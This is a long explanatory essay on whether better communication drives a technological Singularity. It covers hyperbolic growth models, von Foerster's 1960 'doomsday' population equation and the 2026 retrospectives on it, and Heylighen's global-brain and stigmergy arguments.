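# Whether better communication drives a technological Singularity, and whether individuals can bring it forward

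## The claim and the terms it needs

A technological Singularity is a transition after which technology changes too fast, or minds become too capable, for earlier ways of predicting the future to work. The idea is at least as old as 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Most people who now expect such a transition expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it. Another account holds that the main cause is communication. On this account, people who exchange ideas easily invent faster, and some of their inventions make the exchange easier still, so invention keeps accelerating until it leads to a Singularity.

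In 2007 the Brussels systems theorist Francis Heylighen described this loop in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. People share a medium, meaning whatever part of their surroundings they use to communicate and work together. Someone who solves a problem leaves the solution in the medium, where others find it and improve on it without planning to cooperate, as happens on Wikipedia. Everyone gains from a better medium, so people also have reason to improve it, and each improvement lets later solutions spread and develop faster.

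The economist Robin Hanson, in *A History Of Foom*, reached a similar conclusion from three times when growth rates jumped and stayed high. Early humans outpaced other animals because they could reliably copy one another's behaviour. Farmers outpaced foragers because long trade routes carried domesticated seeds and animals, innovations that could spread without anyone having to explain them. Industrial growth also began on farms, where amateur scientists ran small trials and reported what worked, through journals and meetings, to people growing similar crops elsewhere. These explanations rest more on judgement than measurement. Hanson concedes that many things changed at once in each case, and it is hard to identify which change enabled the others.

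The account combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Better communication speeds up invention.
2. Inventions improve communication.
3. The resulting loop, the communication feedback, is strong enough for runaway growth.
4. One person can change when the transition comes.

Of these, the easiest to show is that inventions improve communication. Heylighen estimates that a courier on horseback who took a month to deliver a letter of 10,000 bytes moved about 0.03 bits of information per second. The telegraph moved about 3, the first links between computers in the 1960s 300, and fibre-optic cables billions, a gain of about 100 billion times over the courier. The courier figure is rough, since a courier with a hundred letters would have carried a hundred times as much, but correcting for that would still leave a gain of about a billion times. The gain is in transmission only, as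 reading speed has not increased comparably since 1800.

Even if communication and invention help each other, progress can continue indefinitely without running away if each improvement in one yields only a little more of the other. One person's influence is a separate question. A runaway might involve so many contributors that removing any one of them would change nothing, or it might depend on a single early step. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) allowed for both, arguing that a Singularity will happen if it can, but also that small things set off even the largest avalanche.

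### Three senses of "Singularity"

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings of the term and identified three main groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made much the same division in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

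The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "Singularity" in the sense of accelerating change. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of progress supplies better tools for the next, and defined the Singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history. On this view, growth never becomes infinite but looks vertical to people whose thinking has not sped up. Replying to a critic in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see.

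For Vinge, the Singularity is centrally a loss of foresight caused by the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He expects technology to create entities more intelligent than humans, after which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers felt this first because they try to imagine the future concretely and had begun to find that they couldn't see past a certain point. Fast progress without superhuman minds would not count as a Singularity, since it would only produce a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

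The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines.

These ideas support one another in their mild versions, but, as Yudkowsky observed, their strong versions contradict one another. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099. To trust that forecast, they have to reject the strong form of Vinge's thesis, that nobody can foresee what a superior mind will do, and the strong form of Good's, that progress departs from the old trend as soon as such minds take over the research.

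The same confusion affects forecast dates. Heylighen lists four: 2005 to 2030, 2026, 2045, and 2052 give or take ten years. Vinge's range, the earliest, is for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The 2026 date comes from a curve fitted to world population, 2045 from Kurzweil's trends in technology, and 2052 from population, economic and financial data. Because the forecasts are of different events, they cannot confirm one another, even though they seem to agree roughly on about 2040.

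The announcements of 2026 also mix the senses. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects several, from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the founders of the payments company Stripe, who told investors that the world had entered the Singularity on January 1. Stripe's evidence concerns accelerating change. New sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and incorporations through its service for founding companies more than doubled. In *Import AI 477*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a lecture to the International Monetary Fund and wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". He was referring to science, where AI now works at the frontier, sometimes alone.

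Kahn's most striking example of that comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased AI model, addressing more than 370 open problems, and mathematicians expect to need months or years to work through the proofs. This is the kind of acceleration the communication account predicts, but the model produced results faster than people could take them in, so communication among humans did not set the pace.

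### Vinge's four routes

Vinge also saw communication as a way to create superhuman minds. He named four routes to such minds. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might wake up together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depend on better computer hardware.

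Networks and interfaces belong to what Vinge called Intelligence Amplification, in contrast to AI. He reasoned that every improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. His practical proposals included teams of humans and programs at chess tournaments, portable access to networks, and software that would let a committee pool its members' expertise without their egos getting in the way. He thought the power of the internet was "vastly underestimated", and that amplification was very likely a much easier route than pure AI because it builds on minds that already work.

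That judgement now looks doubtful, because the announcements of 2026 rest on AI. But Vinge also expected the two lines of work to advance each other, and a chatbot that explains a paper to its reader belongs to both. Under the routes he described, a Singularity in his demanding sense does not require a machine that thinks alone. A network of people could in principle qualify, provided that it became superhumanly intelligent and did not merely exchange messages faster.

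### The growth equation

Whether a feedback loop runs away depends on how strongly progress so far adds to the speed of further progress. Economists and forecasters commonly express this with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of technology, or of some other capability, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent r sets the strength of the feedback. When A doubles, the speed of progress is multiplied by 2^r, which is about 1.4 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1, and 4 if r is 2.

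Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.02, with time in years, so that growth begins at 2% a year in every case. For r = 0.5, A = (1 + 0.01t)², a polynomial. For r = 1, A = e^(0.02t), an exponential. For r = 2, dividing both sides by A² and integrating from t = 0 gives 1 − 1/A = 0.02t, so A = 1/(1 − 0.02t), a hyperbola. The denominator in this formula reaches zero at t = 50.

| Year | r = 0.5 (polynomial) | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 2 (hyperbolic) |
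|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 45 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 100 | 4 | 7.39 | no value |

Doubling times show the difference best. With r = 0.5, the first doubling takes 41 years and the next 59. With r = 1, every doubling takes about 35 years. With r = 2, the first takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into fifty years. Mathematicians say a quantity has a finite-time singularity when it grows without limit as it approaches a definite date. After ten years, though, the three columns differ by less than 4%, which is smaller than the error in most historical data, so a historian cannot tell from a short run of figures which curve the world is on.

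The date is sensitive to the exponent. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) solved the equation for exponents of the form (n+1)/n. He found that if A starts at 1 and k is 1, A becomes infinite at time n. At the table's slower pace, this happens in year 100 for an exponent of 1.5 and in year 500 for an exponent of 1.1.

Exponential growth never reaches a literal singularity, which requires super-exponential growth, meaning growth faster than any exponential. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of Moore's law, which multiplied computing capacity about ten billion times in fifty years but was still only exponential. In this equation, every r above 1 produces super-exponential growth and a date for the singularity. Other equations allow super-exponential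 growth with no such date, as the philosopher Toby Ord showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

It is unclear what A measures. Ord illustrates the problem with computer chess, where strength has risen roughly in a straight line on the usual Elo rating scale. Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Technology and communication have no agreed unit either, and changing the unit can change the exponent. A finite-time singularity remains after taking logarithms, however, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

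### What the infinity means

The claim is that a hyperbola may describe a long stretch of growth better than an exponential does, until something the model leaves out takes over. The infinite entry in the table is not a forecast of infinite technology, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite. Physicists also read singularities as signs of where a theory stops applying. Sandberg quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted such curves to population and economic data, as saying that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

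Some economists have been stricter, accepting only exponential growth. Sandberg describes a paper that rules out every r above 1 because knowledge can't become infinite in finite time, and every r below 1 because knowledge would have started from nothing at a definite date in the past (a hundred years before the start in the table's polynomial case). Sandberg objects that a simple model of a complicated process doesn't need to hold for all time. This seems right, since the same standard would rule out exponential models of any population that eventually runs short of food.

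How useful the model's date is depends on how high the real limit on growth is. If the hyperbolic growth in the table stops at a thousand times the starting level, it reaches that limit eighteen days before the fifty-year mark, so the model's date for the change of regime is almost exactly right. If the limit is only twice the starting level, the model fails in year 25 and the date is meaningless.

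Opinion on the acceleration divides three ways. Heylighen and Hanson think better communication drives it by letting people share and build on one another's innovations. Good and Yudkowsky think intelligence drives it, so the decisive step is making better minds. Others, including the forecaster Theodore Modis, think technological growth follows an S-shaped curve and will level off.

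## Population models in which communication produces runaway growth

The strongest early case for the communication feedback is the population model in *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. They argued that creatures able to communicate should multiply faster as their numbers grow, derived an equation from this, and fitted it to nearly two thousand years of human population history. The article, published in *Science*, took its full title from the result that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 if growth continued as before.

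### From coalitions to a hyperbola

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so each extra fly leaves the others worse off, and their number levels off. Von Foerster and his students accepted this for creatures that communicate too poorly to do anything but compete, but argued that creatures that communicate well can form coalitions. Once the links among them are strong enough, the whole population acts like one player in a two-player game against nature. A bigger coalition may be more versatile, so newcomers can make the environment less dangerous and improve living conditions. The researchers thought humans were such a species, and cited the growth of cities and, more recently, of mass communication.

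To put this into mathematics, let N be the population and a its "productivity", which in the paper means births minus deaths per head per year. Then

dN/dt = aN

If a is constant, growth is exponential. If a falls steadily as N rises, as with the flies, N follows an S-shaped curve. For communicating creatures the authors assumed that a rises with N:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here a₀ is a constant, and k is an exponent to estimate from the data (a different quantity from the constant k that sets the pace in dA/dt = kA^r). Substituting this into the first equation gives

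dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the general growth equation with exponent r = 1 + 1/k. Because r is greater than 1 for every positive k, the assumption alone guarantees a finite-time singularity, and the data only determine when it occurs.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrate. The result is −kN^(−1/k) = a₀t + C, where C is a constant. The left side reaches zero only when N is infinite. If that happens at a date t₀, then C = −a₀t₀, and so kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t). Writing T for the time left, t₀ − t, and solving for N gives

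N = K/T^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k

The growth rate per head is k/T, where T is the time left before the date, so it rises as the date approaches. The population doubles each time T^k halves, which takes about half the remaining time if k is close to 1.

### The fit and the forecast

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the mid-twentieth century, and discarded any that seemed to be copied from another. They then chose the constants that best fit the data. The singular date t₀ was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, K was 1.79 × 10¹¹, and k was 0.990. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve.

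With k at 0.990, r is 2.01, almost exactly the hyperbolic case. The authors introduced a as a "weak function" of N, but at this value of k, doubling the population doubles the growth rate per head, so the feedback is stronger than their wording suggests.

They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, which is longer ago than any estimate of the age of the universe. They remarked drily that the assumption of communication loses some of its meaning in the remote past.

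The table sets the formula beside what happened.

| Year | Years left (T) | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Doubling time by the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 34 |
| 1990 | 36.87 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 19 |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 14 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 27 | 7.9 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 1.87 | 96 | 8.2 | 0.9 |

For thirty years the forecast did well, though it slightly underestimated the population. "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", a 1987 follow-up paper by Umpleby that he lists in *Papers on World Population*, reports this in its title, and the table confirms it. By 2020, however, the formula gave more than three times the real figure.

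Writers give two dates for the formula's failure, and both are right because they refer to different quantities. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), an article by the historian Alan MacEachern, puts it around 1993. *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* puts the start of the divergence just after the early 1970s. The growth rate dropped below the formula's k/T in the 1970s, but the population was above the curve at the time, and the curve did not overtake it until the early 1990s. The earlier date matters more for the theory, which is about the growth rate.

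The feedback has since turned from positive to negative. In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) used a model that allows either kind of feedback to fit the United Nations' projection for 2025 to 2050. They found that growth per head falls as the population rises, from about 0.88% a year to 0.49%, whereas von Foerster's formula requires 53% in 2025. Because they fitted a projection, their result adds no evidence to what the United Nations already expects, but it shows how far the present pattern is from a hyperbola. They also use the model to consider another self-amplifying population, humanoid robots that help to build more robots, but that part is hypothetical and has no data behind it yet.

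The formula also fits the distant past less closely than the 7% suggests. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) reproduces world population estimates compiled by the economist Michael Kremer. They give 170 million people in AD 1 and 265 million in AD 1000, while the formula gives about 95 million and 187 million. The formula therefore has the population nearly doubling in that millennium, but in Kremer's series it grew by 56%, with no growth between 200 and 400. Nobody counted the world's population in those centuries, so the 7% depends on which estimates one uses.

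### Inventors and accumulated knowledge

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, arrived at nearly the same curve without mentioning coalitions. Collins (2013) explains in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* that Kremer combined two ideas: more people have more ideas, and in a poor agricultural world any rise in income soon leads to population growth.

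In the simplest version, the amount of land is fixed and output is AN^α, where A is the level of technology, N is the population, and α is between 0 and 1. Output per head is then AN^(α−1), which falls as N rises. If births and deaths keep output per head at a subsistence level y, then N^(1−α) = A/y. Better technology therefore allows a larger population, and the growth rate of N is the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α.

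Suppose also that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and that each invention improves technology by a given percentage. Technology then grows at a rate gN, where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two halves together gives

dN/dt = (g/(1 − α))N²

Kremer predicted that over most of history the population's growth rate would be proportional to its size, and found that it was. This relationship is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1.

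The number of inventors takes the place of the coalition. Everyone can benefit from their inventions because technology is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for others. A million farmers can use the same plough design without raising the cost of inventing it. But nonrivalry doesn't explain how ideas spread. The equation has a single A for the whole world, as if every invention reached everybody at once.

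The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev dropped the assumption that population keeps exactly to its limit. Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, used a pair of equations:

dN/dt = a(bK − N)N

dK/dt = cNK

K now stands for the level of technology and knowledge, bK for the number of people the earth can support at that level, and a, b and c are constants. In the first equation, population grows quickly when it is far below bK and stops growing when it reaches bK. In the second, knowledge grows in proportion to both the number of people and the knowledge they already have. The second equation is Kremer's assumption about technology with different symbols, since his growth rate of gN also means that each person adds more when more is already known.

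The pair of equations also leads to hyperbolic growth, because more knowledge makes room for more people, who produce more knowledge. Dividing each equation by its own variable gives a growth rate of a(bK − N) for N and cN for K. When population is a small share of the limit bK, it grows faster than knowledge, and the share rises. When the share is too high, it falls. It settles at a/(a + c), where the two growth rates are equal. From then on population grows at the rate cN, so dN/dt = cN².

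Korotayev reported that the equations account for 96.2% to 99.78% of the variation in world population over the past 12,000 years. *Systemic Boundary Issues in the Light of Mathematical Modeling of World-System Evolution* lists a family of such models, beginning with the political scientist Rein Taagepera's in 1976, and calls their description of population growth extremely accurate.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a least-squares fit to raw totals depends mostly on the largest numbers. A curve can match the last two centuries, miss the previous ten thousand years by a wide margin, and still account for close to 100% of the variation. For example, *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* fits a steeper hyperbola, with T squared in the denominator, to world economic output from AD 1 to 1973. The curve, which becomes infinite on Saturday,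 23 July 2005, accounts for 99.86% of the variation. But it gives an output of about 4 billion dollars for AD 1, while the historian Angus Maddison's standard estimate is around 100 billion.

### Whether the models measure communication

None of these models contains a variable for communication. Von Foerster and his students explained in words why populations of communicating creatures should grow faster as they get larger, but they measured only population size. The models therefore bear on only one claim in the communication account, that some kind of feedback loop was strong enough to produce runaway growth. They assume that communication speeds up invention, and their equations leave out the other half of the loop, in which inventions improve communication.

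In Korotayev's account, communication matters because a hyperbola can fit world totals so well only if most of the world's population belongs to a reasonably well integrated "world system". But he inferred the integration from the fit. He could have tested the claim by measuring integration independently, for example by the volume of trade or the time news took to travel.

The equations imply that connecting two equal, isolated populations should double their combined growth, which can be tested. If a connected population of N people grows by cN² a year, two halves with no contact would each grow by c(N/2)², or cN²/2 in total. For most of the period that von Foerster fitted, the Americas had no regular contact with Europe, Asia and Africa, but his world totals add these populations together as if they formed one coalition. The effect of contact can't be measured from such totals, which is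 why Kremer also compared societies that had been cut off from one another.

Another test is whether c rises as communication improves, since easier exchange of ideas should make a population of a given size a more effective coalition. The 1960 fit cannot show such a rise because it uses the same constants from the Roman Empire to the age of television. Kremer's series allows a rough check, because under dN/dt = cN² the value of c is the fall in 1/N divided by the number of years. From 1000 BC to AD 1, when population in the series rose from 50 million to 170 million, c was about 1.4% a year per billion people. It was about 0.2% from AD 1 to 1000 and about 0.5% from 1750 to 1950.

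The rise from the second figure to the third fits the communication account, though better medicine and science could explain it equally well. The first figure counts against the account, because it puts the strongest feedback in an age when most of the world had no paper, let alone printing. The ancient estimates are poor enough that this may be an accident of the data, and communication could also have improved in ways unrelated to the speed of messages, such as the spread of the alphabet. Still, the fit to long-run population data shows no sign that the feedback strengthened steadily as communication improved.

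The curve also fits explanations other than communication. The mathematician Sarah Hart, who discussed the paper on BBC radio, makes the same argument about thinking in *News just in* (Hart, 2026): people, unlike bacteria, can think, and their creativity and ingenuity let the population escape the usual limits. The equation fits this version equally well, because doubling the number of people also doubles the number of thinkers.

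More fundamentally, population is a poor stand-in for technology today. In Kremer's model the two rise together because people respond to every gain in income by having more children. Where they stop doing so, population can level off while invention goes on accelerating. The 1960 forecast therefore failed because the link between technology and births broke, which doesn't by itself show that the feedback between people and ideas has weakened. But new ideas no longer bring a matching increase in the number of people who come up with them, and without that increase neither Kremer's model nor Korotayev's produces runaway growth.

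### Doomsday arrives

The paper drew public attention in 1960. Time magazine reported that von Foerster predicted extinction with "earnest and scholarly equations", and the comic strip *Pogo* took up the story. According to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), a report by the news site bdnews24, mathematicians and demographers attacked the work as "ridiculous" in *Science*'s letters pages. The authors stood by their calculations.

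As the date approached, *Science* published *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, a retrospective on the paper by Javier Birchenall. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha replied a week before the date with *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026). He credits Birchenall with recovering an often forgotten innovation in modelling, along with its successes and eventual failure, but thinks Birchenall took a tongue-in-cheek article too literally. Rocha had discussed the article with von Foerster and says von Foerster's aim was to urge people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it. He also sees in it the more general point that complex systems adapt and regulate themselves, so nobody can safely predict their future by extending their past.

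Popular coverage mostly treated the paper as a failed forecast. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called the estimate "dead wrong" and noted that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated that, under the formula, the population would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

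On the predicted day, the population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster chose the date as a joke because it was his birthday, and that the science did not support such precision. The central estimate in von Foerster's paper, 2026.87, happens to fall in the middle of November, but the paper gives an error of five and a half years either way, a range from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032. Population figures already rule out the forecast, even though that range has not ended. If the singularity were due at the end of the range and the other constants stayed the same, there would have been about 25 billion people in 2025, far more than there were.

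MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found no clear answer to whether the authors believed their own forecast. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and always stayed in character in public. But when *Science* sent him a letter that made fun of the article, he himself mistook it for serious criticism and wrote a withering reply, which he had to revise at the last minute.

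The article's closing pages support Rocha on the main point. There the authors called for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would hold the population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. At the time this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. But they expected the mechanism to be "extraordinarily difficult" to set up, and they presented it as something people would have to build on purpose, not as a prediction that the system would regulate itself. They also left open how much compulsion it might involve. The existing proposals they cited included legislation and heavy taxes on large families, and MacEachern wonders whether they had birth control or coercion in mind.

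The birth rate today is slightly less than half what it was in 1960, so the world has made the cut they asked for, largely without a peoplo-stat. Cohen's other criticism is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, in which growth per person can only rise as the population grows. It is less fair to the article, which argued that "in a highly communicating society" there is no need to wait for famine or disease, because people can take control of their own growth. The article thus gave communication two opposite effects, making runaway growth possible and giving people the means to stop it, but the equation includes only the first.

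## The argument that a connected humanity becomes a single mind

In the population models, every invention reaches everybody at once. Heylighen's 2007 paper tried to explain how ideas spread from person to person and where the process leads. He expects people, computers and the links between them to become a "global brain", a single system that thinks on a planetary scale. He expects this by about 2040, give or take a decade or two, but is much less sure of the date than of the transition itself.

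### Friction

Heylighen begins with competition, which tends to favor whoever gets the same result with less effort. Efficient methods therefore spread, and society does more and more with less. He calls this "ephemeralization", a word he took from the designer Buckminster Fuller. It reduces friction, by which he means any loss of material, energy or information along the way.

Friction limits how far an effect can travel. A good shot can set a dozen hard billiard balls rolling one after another, but with balls of soft clay the motion dies almost at once. Gossip fades in a similar way. As news of an accident passes from a neighbour to an aunt to a friend, soon little of the original account is left. But people can forward an email about the accident any number of times without changing it.

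Small improvements at each step add up over a long chain. If every retelling keeps 80% of a story, about 11% is left after ten retellings, compared with about 90% if every retelling keeps 99%. This matters for invention because inventors build on work that built on earlier work. Heylighen also sees no clear limit to how far this kind of friction can be reduced. Moving goods always takes some energy, whereas people can copy information as often as they like.

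Better media also save time. Heylighen (1998) had already argued that they shorten the wait before other scientists use a discovery and before the public takes up an invention. The first typewriter patent dates from 1714, but typewriters weren't common until the end of the nineteenth century. Vacuum cleaners and refrigerators took thirty to forty years to reach peak production, while CD players and video recorders spread through society in about ten. These few examples don't isolate the effect of communication. No typewriter sold in quantity until the 1870s, so most of the typewriter's delay was a wait for a machine that worked. In the 2007 paper, Heylighen notes that mobile phones spread faster than the web outside the United States because they were cheaper and easier to learn.

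His other evidence is the speed of transmission, which he thinks has grown much faster than exponentially. If so, the doubling time should keep falling. The table uses his speeds and dates the courier to 1800, the telegraph to 1845 and the first computer links to 1965.

| Medium | Bits per second | Compared with | Average doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier, 1800 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Telegraph, 1845 | 3 | Courier | 7 |
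| Computer link, 1965 | 300 | Telegraph | 18 |
| Basic modem, 2007 | 60,000 | Computer link of 1965 | 5.5 |
| Fibre-optic cable, 2007 | 3 billion | Computer link of 1965 | 1.8 |

The figures show enormous growth but not a steady acceleration. Growth slowed after the telegraph and then sped up, but most of the later increase comes from comparing an ordinary link of the 1960s with the most powerful long-distance cables of 2007, which many users share. Using a basic modem instead is fairer, and gives a doubling time not much shorter than the one two centuries ago.

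They also leave out delay. The telegraph was new because a message no longer took a month to arrive. Delay may matter more than volume for the communication feedback, because it helps set the generation time, which is the time the loop takes to go round once.

### Stigmergy

To work together, millions of strangers need both faster messages and a shared medium where they can build on what others leave. Heylighen calls building on others' work this way stigmergy, a term that the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé invented to explain how termites build nests without a plan. As Heylighen describes it in *Stigmergy*, an essay of February 2026, an action leaves a mark in the medium, and the mark prompts someone to take the next action. A termite drops its grain of soil where other grains already lie, which makes the spot more attractive to the next termite. The workers don't need to meet, agree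 or even be there at the same time.

The 2007 paper distinguishes two kinds of stigmergy. The first, quantitative stigmergy, ranks options that already exist. Ants that find food strengthen the scent trail on the way home, so more ants follow it. Google originally ranked web pages in a similar way, by counting the links that led to each page, directly or indirectly. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed rules that would go further by strengthening the paths people often travelled between pages and weakening the rest, but nobody had applied them to the whole web.

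Qualitative stigmergy produces something new, and Heylighen's main example is Wikipedia. By 2007 a few dozen people had edited a typical article, and most had never communicated directly. One adds a paragraph, another corrects it, and a third finds wording that both can accept. The site keeps every earlier version, so anyone can undo damage. He sees this as evolution by trial and error, in which readers leave good passages alone and replace poor ones.

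Wikipedia is good evidence that strangers can build on one another's work, but weaker evidence that they can invent things together. Its rules forbid original research, so its contributors compile what others have discovered. They also rely on discussion pages and administrators more than the comparison with termites suggests. Open-source software, which Heylighen also mentions, is better evidence of invention because its contributors make new things.

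Programmers can also run a piece of code to see whether it works, just as an ant finds food before reinforcing a trail. Much of the web lacks such a check, since a link shows only that somebody found the page worth linking to. Stigmergy should therefore speed up invention most where people can test a contribution quickly and easily.

### Human potential

Heylighen accepts that population stopped following von Foerster's hyperbola in the early 1960s. He argues that as life becomes safer, parents do better by investing more in fewer children. But he thinks the feedback survived in another form, with healthier, richer and better-educated people each inventing more, and their inventions improving health, wealth and education in turn. The hyperbolic growth may have moved from the number of people to their "human potential", in which case technology should continue to grow hyperbolically.

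Korotayev's equation for knowledge shows what this requires. Suppose each of N people has potential h, so that knowledge K grows according to

dK/dt = cNhK

If N stays constant and h rises in proportion to K, the right-hand side is proportional to K² and growth is hyperbolic. If h rises as a smaller power of K, growth still reaches a singularity in finite time, but later. If h levels off, growth is only exponential.

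Some parts of human potential clearly have limits. Nobody can be more than fully healthy, and each extra year of education leaves one less year for inventing. The tools people use have no such obvious limit, so the claim is more plausible if most of the growth is in the tools. Heylighen admits that human potential is hard to measure, and he calls the shift "conceivable" without testing it.

### Metasystem transitions

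Heylighen takes his picture of the outcome from the physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition* defines a metasystem transition as the joining of copies of a system into a larger system with a new mechanism that controls them. Single cells joined to form multicellular organisms in this way, and conscripts become an army. In computing, a mechanical calculator does arithmetic, a stored program controls the arithmetic, and a compiler for a language such as Fortran produces the program. Each transition creates a new activity, the control of the old one. In Turchin's sequence for living things, movement is control of position, human thinking is control of mental associations, and culture is control of thinking.

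Communication makes the last of these steps possible. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Turchin compares people with ants, which can be so interdependent that a colony is practically one organism. But ants exchange only what they need for basic functions such as feeding and reproduction. A person who tells another that there are wolves in the forest passes on part of a model of the world, which Turchin calls "contact by brain". Language can also hold models too big for any brain, such as when a scout uses his fingers to count enemies entering and leaving a cave. Turchin therefore describes society as a single "super-being" with language as its nervous system and, in the book's last chapter, science as its "super-brain".

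Turchin, in *From Step to Step*, compares transitions that repeat themselves to a child on a giant staircase, who can't climb until big enough to manage one step, and can then climb them all. People who had learned to make a tool could make a second tool to improve the first, then a third to improve the second. Media that help people design better media would work the same way. But the staircase explains only why progress continues, not why it would accelerate, since the child could climb at a constant speed.

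The theory also predicts that the controlled units multiply. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level*, a new control mechanism makes it useful to have more of whatever it controls, as happened with cells. But world population growth has slowed as the internet has spread. The prediction could still hold if the units that multiply are computers and programs rather than people.

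Communication alone may not be enough to cause a transition. organism.earth's *metasystem transition* summarises a theory by Cadell Last, who links the major transitions in human organisation to the combination of new information media and new energy sources. Last suggests that the internet and renewable energy could bring about a fourth transition.

Under Turchin's definition, a network that only carries messages is not a metasystem, because nothing in it controls the parts. Heylighen proposes that the medium itself can become the controller. For example, animals crossing a field flatten the grass, others follow, and eventually the paths influence where the animals walk more than the animals change the paths. He expects the internet to develop similarly, from carrying people's exchanges to directing them. In 2007 he thought it still lacked most of the functions needed for this, though Google's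 rankings were a start.

Turchin saw that a crude comparison between a society and an organism could be used to justify a fascist-type totalitarian state. In the companion paper *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen instead expects hierarchies to decline and individuals to gain autonomy, with the market as a distributed form of control. Turchin and Joslyn give the most literal version of the argument in *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (1990), where they imagine people merging into "super-beings" by directly connecting their nervous systems, though they don't expect everyone to choose this.

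### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes a similar loop, but communication has no special role in it. Feedback from better tools makes progress exponential. In a second feedback, people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth.

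His main evidence is the computing speed that a thousand dollars could buy, which he plotted for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

If the growth rate starts at g and itself grows at a rate h, a quantity A that starts at 1 follows

A = exp[(g/h)(e^(ht) − 1)]

Kurzweil's curve is finite at every date, but it runs into physical limits almost as surely as a hyperbola does. Suppose growth starts at 2% a year, as in the earlier comparison of polynomial, exponential and hyperbolic growth, and the growth rate doubles every ten years. In year 50, when the hyperbola becomes infinite, A is about 7,700. In year 100, A is about 10^128, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

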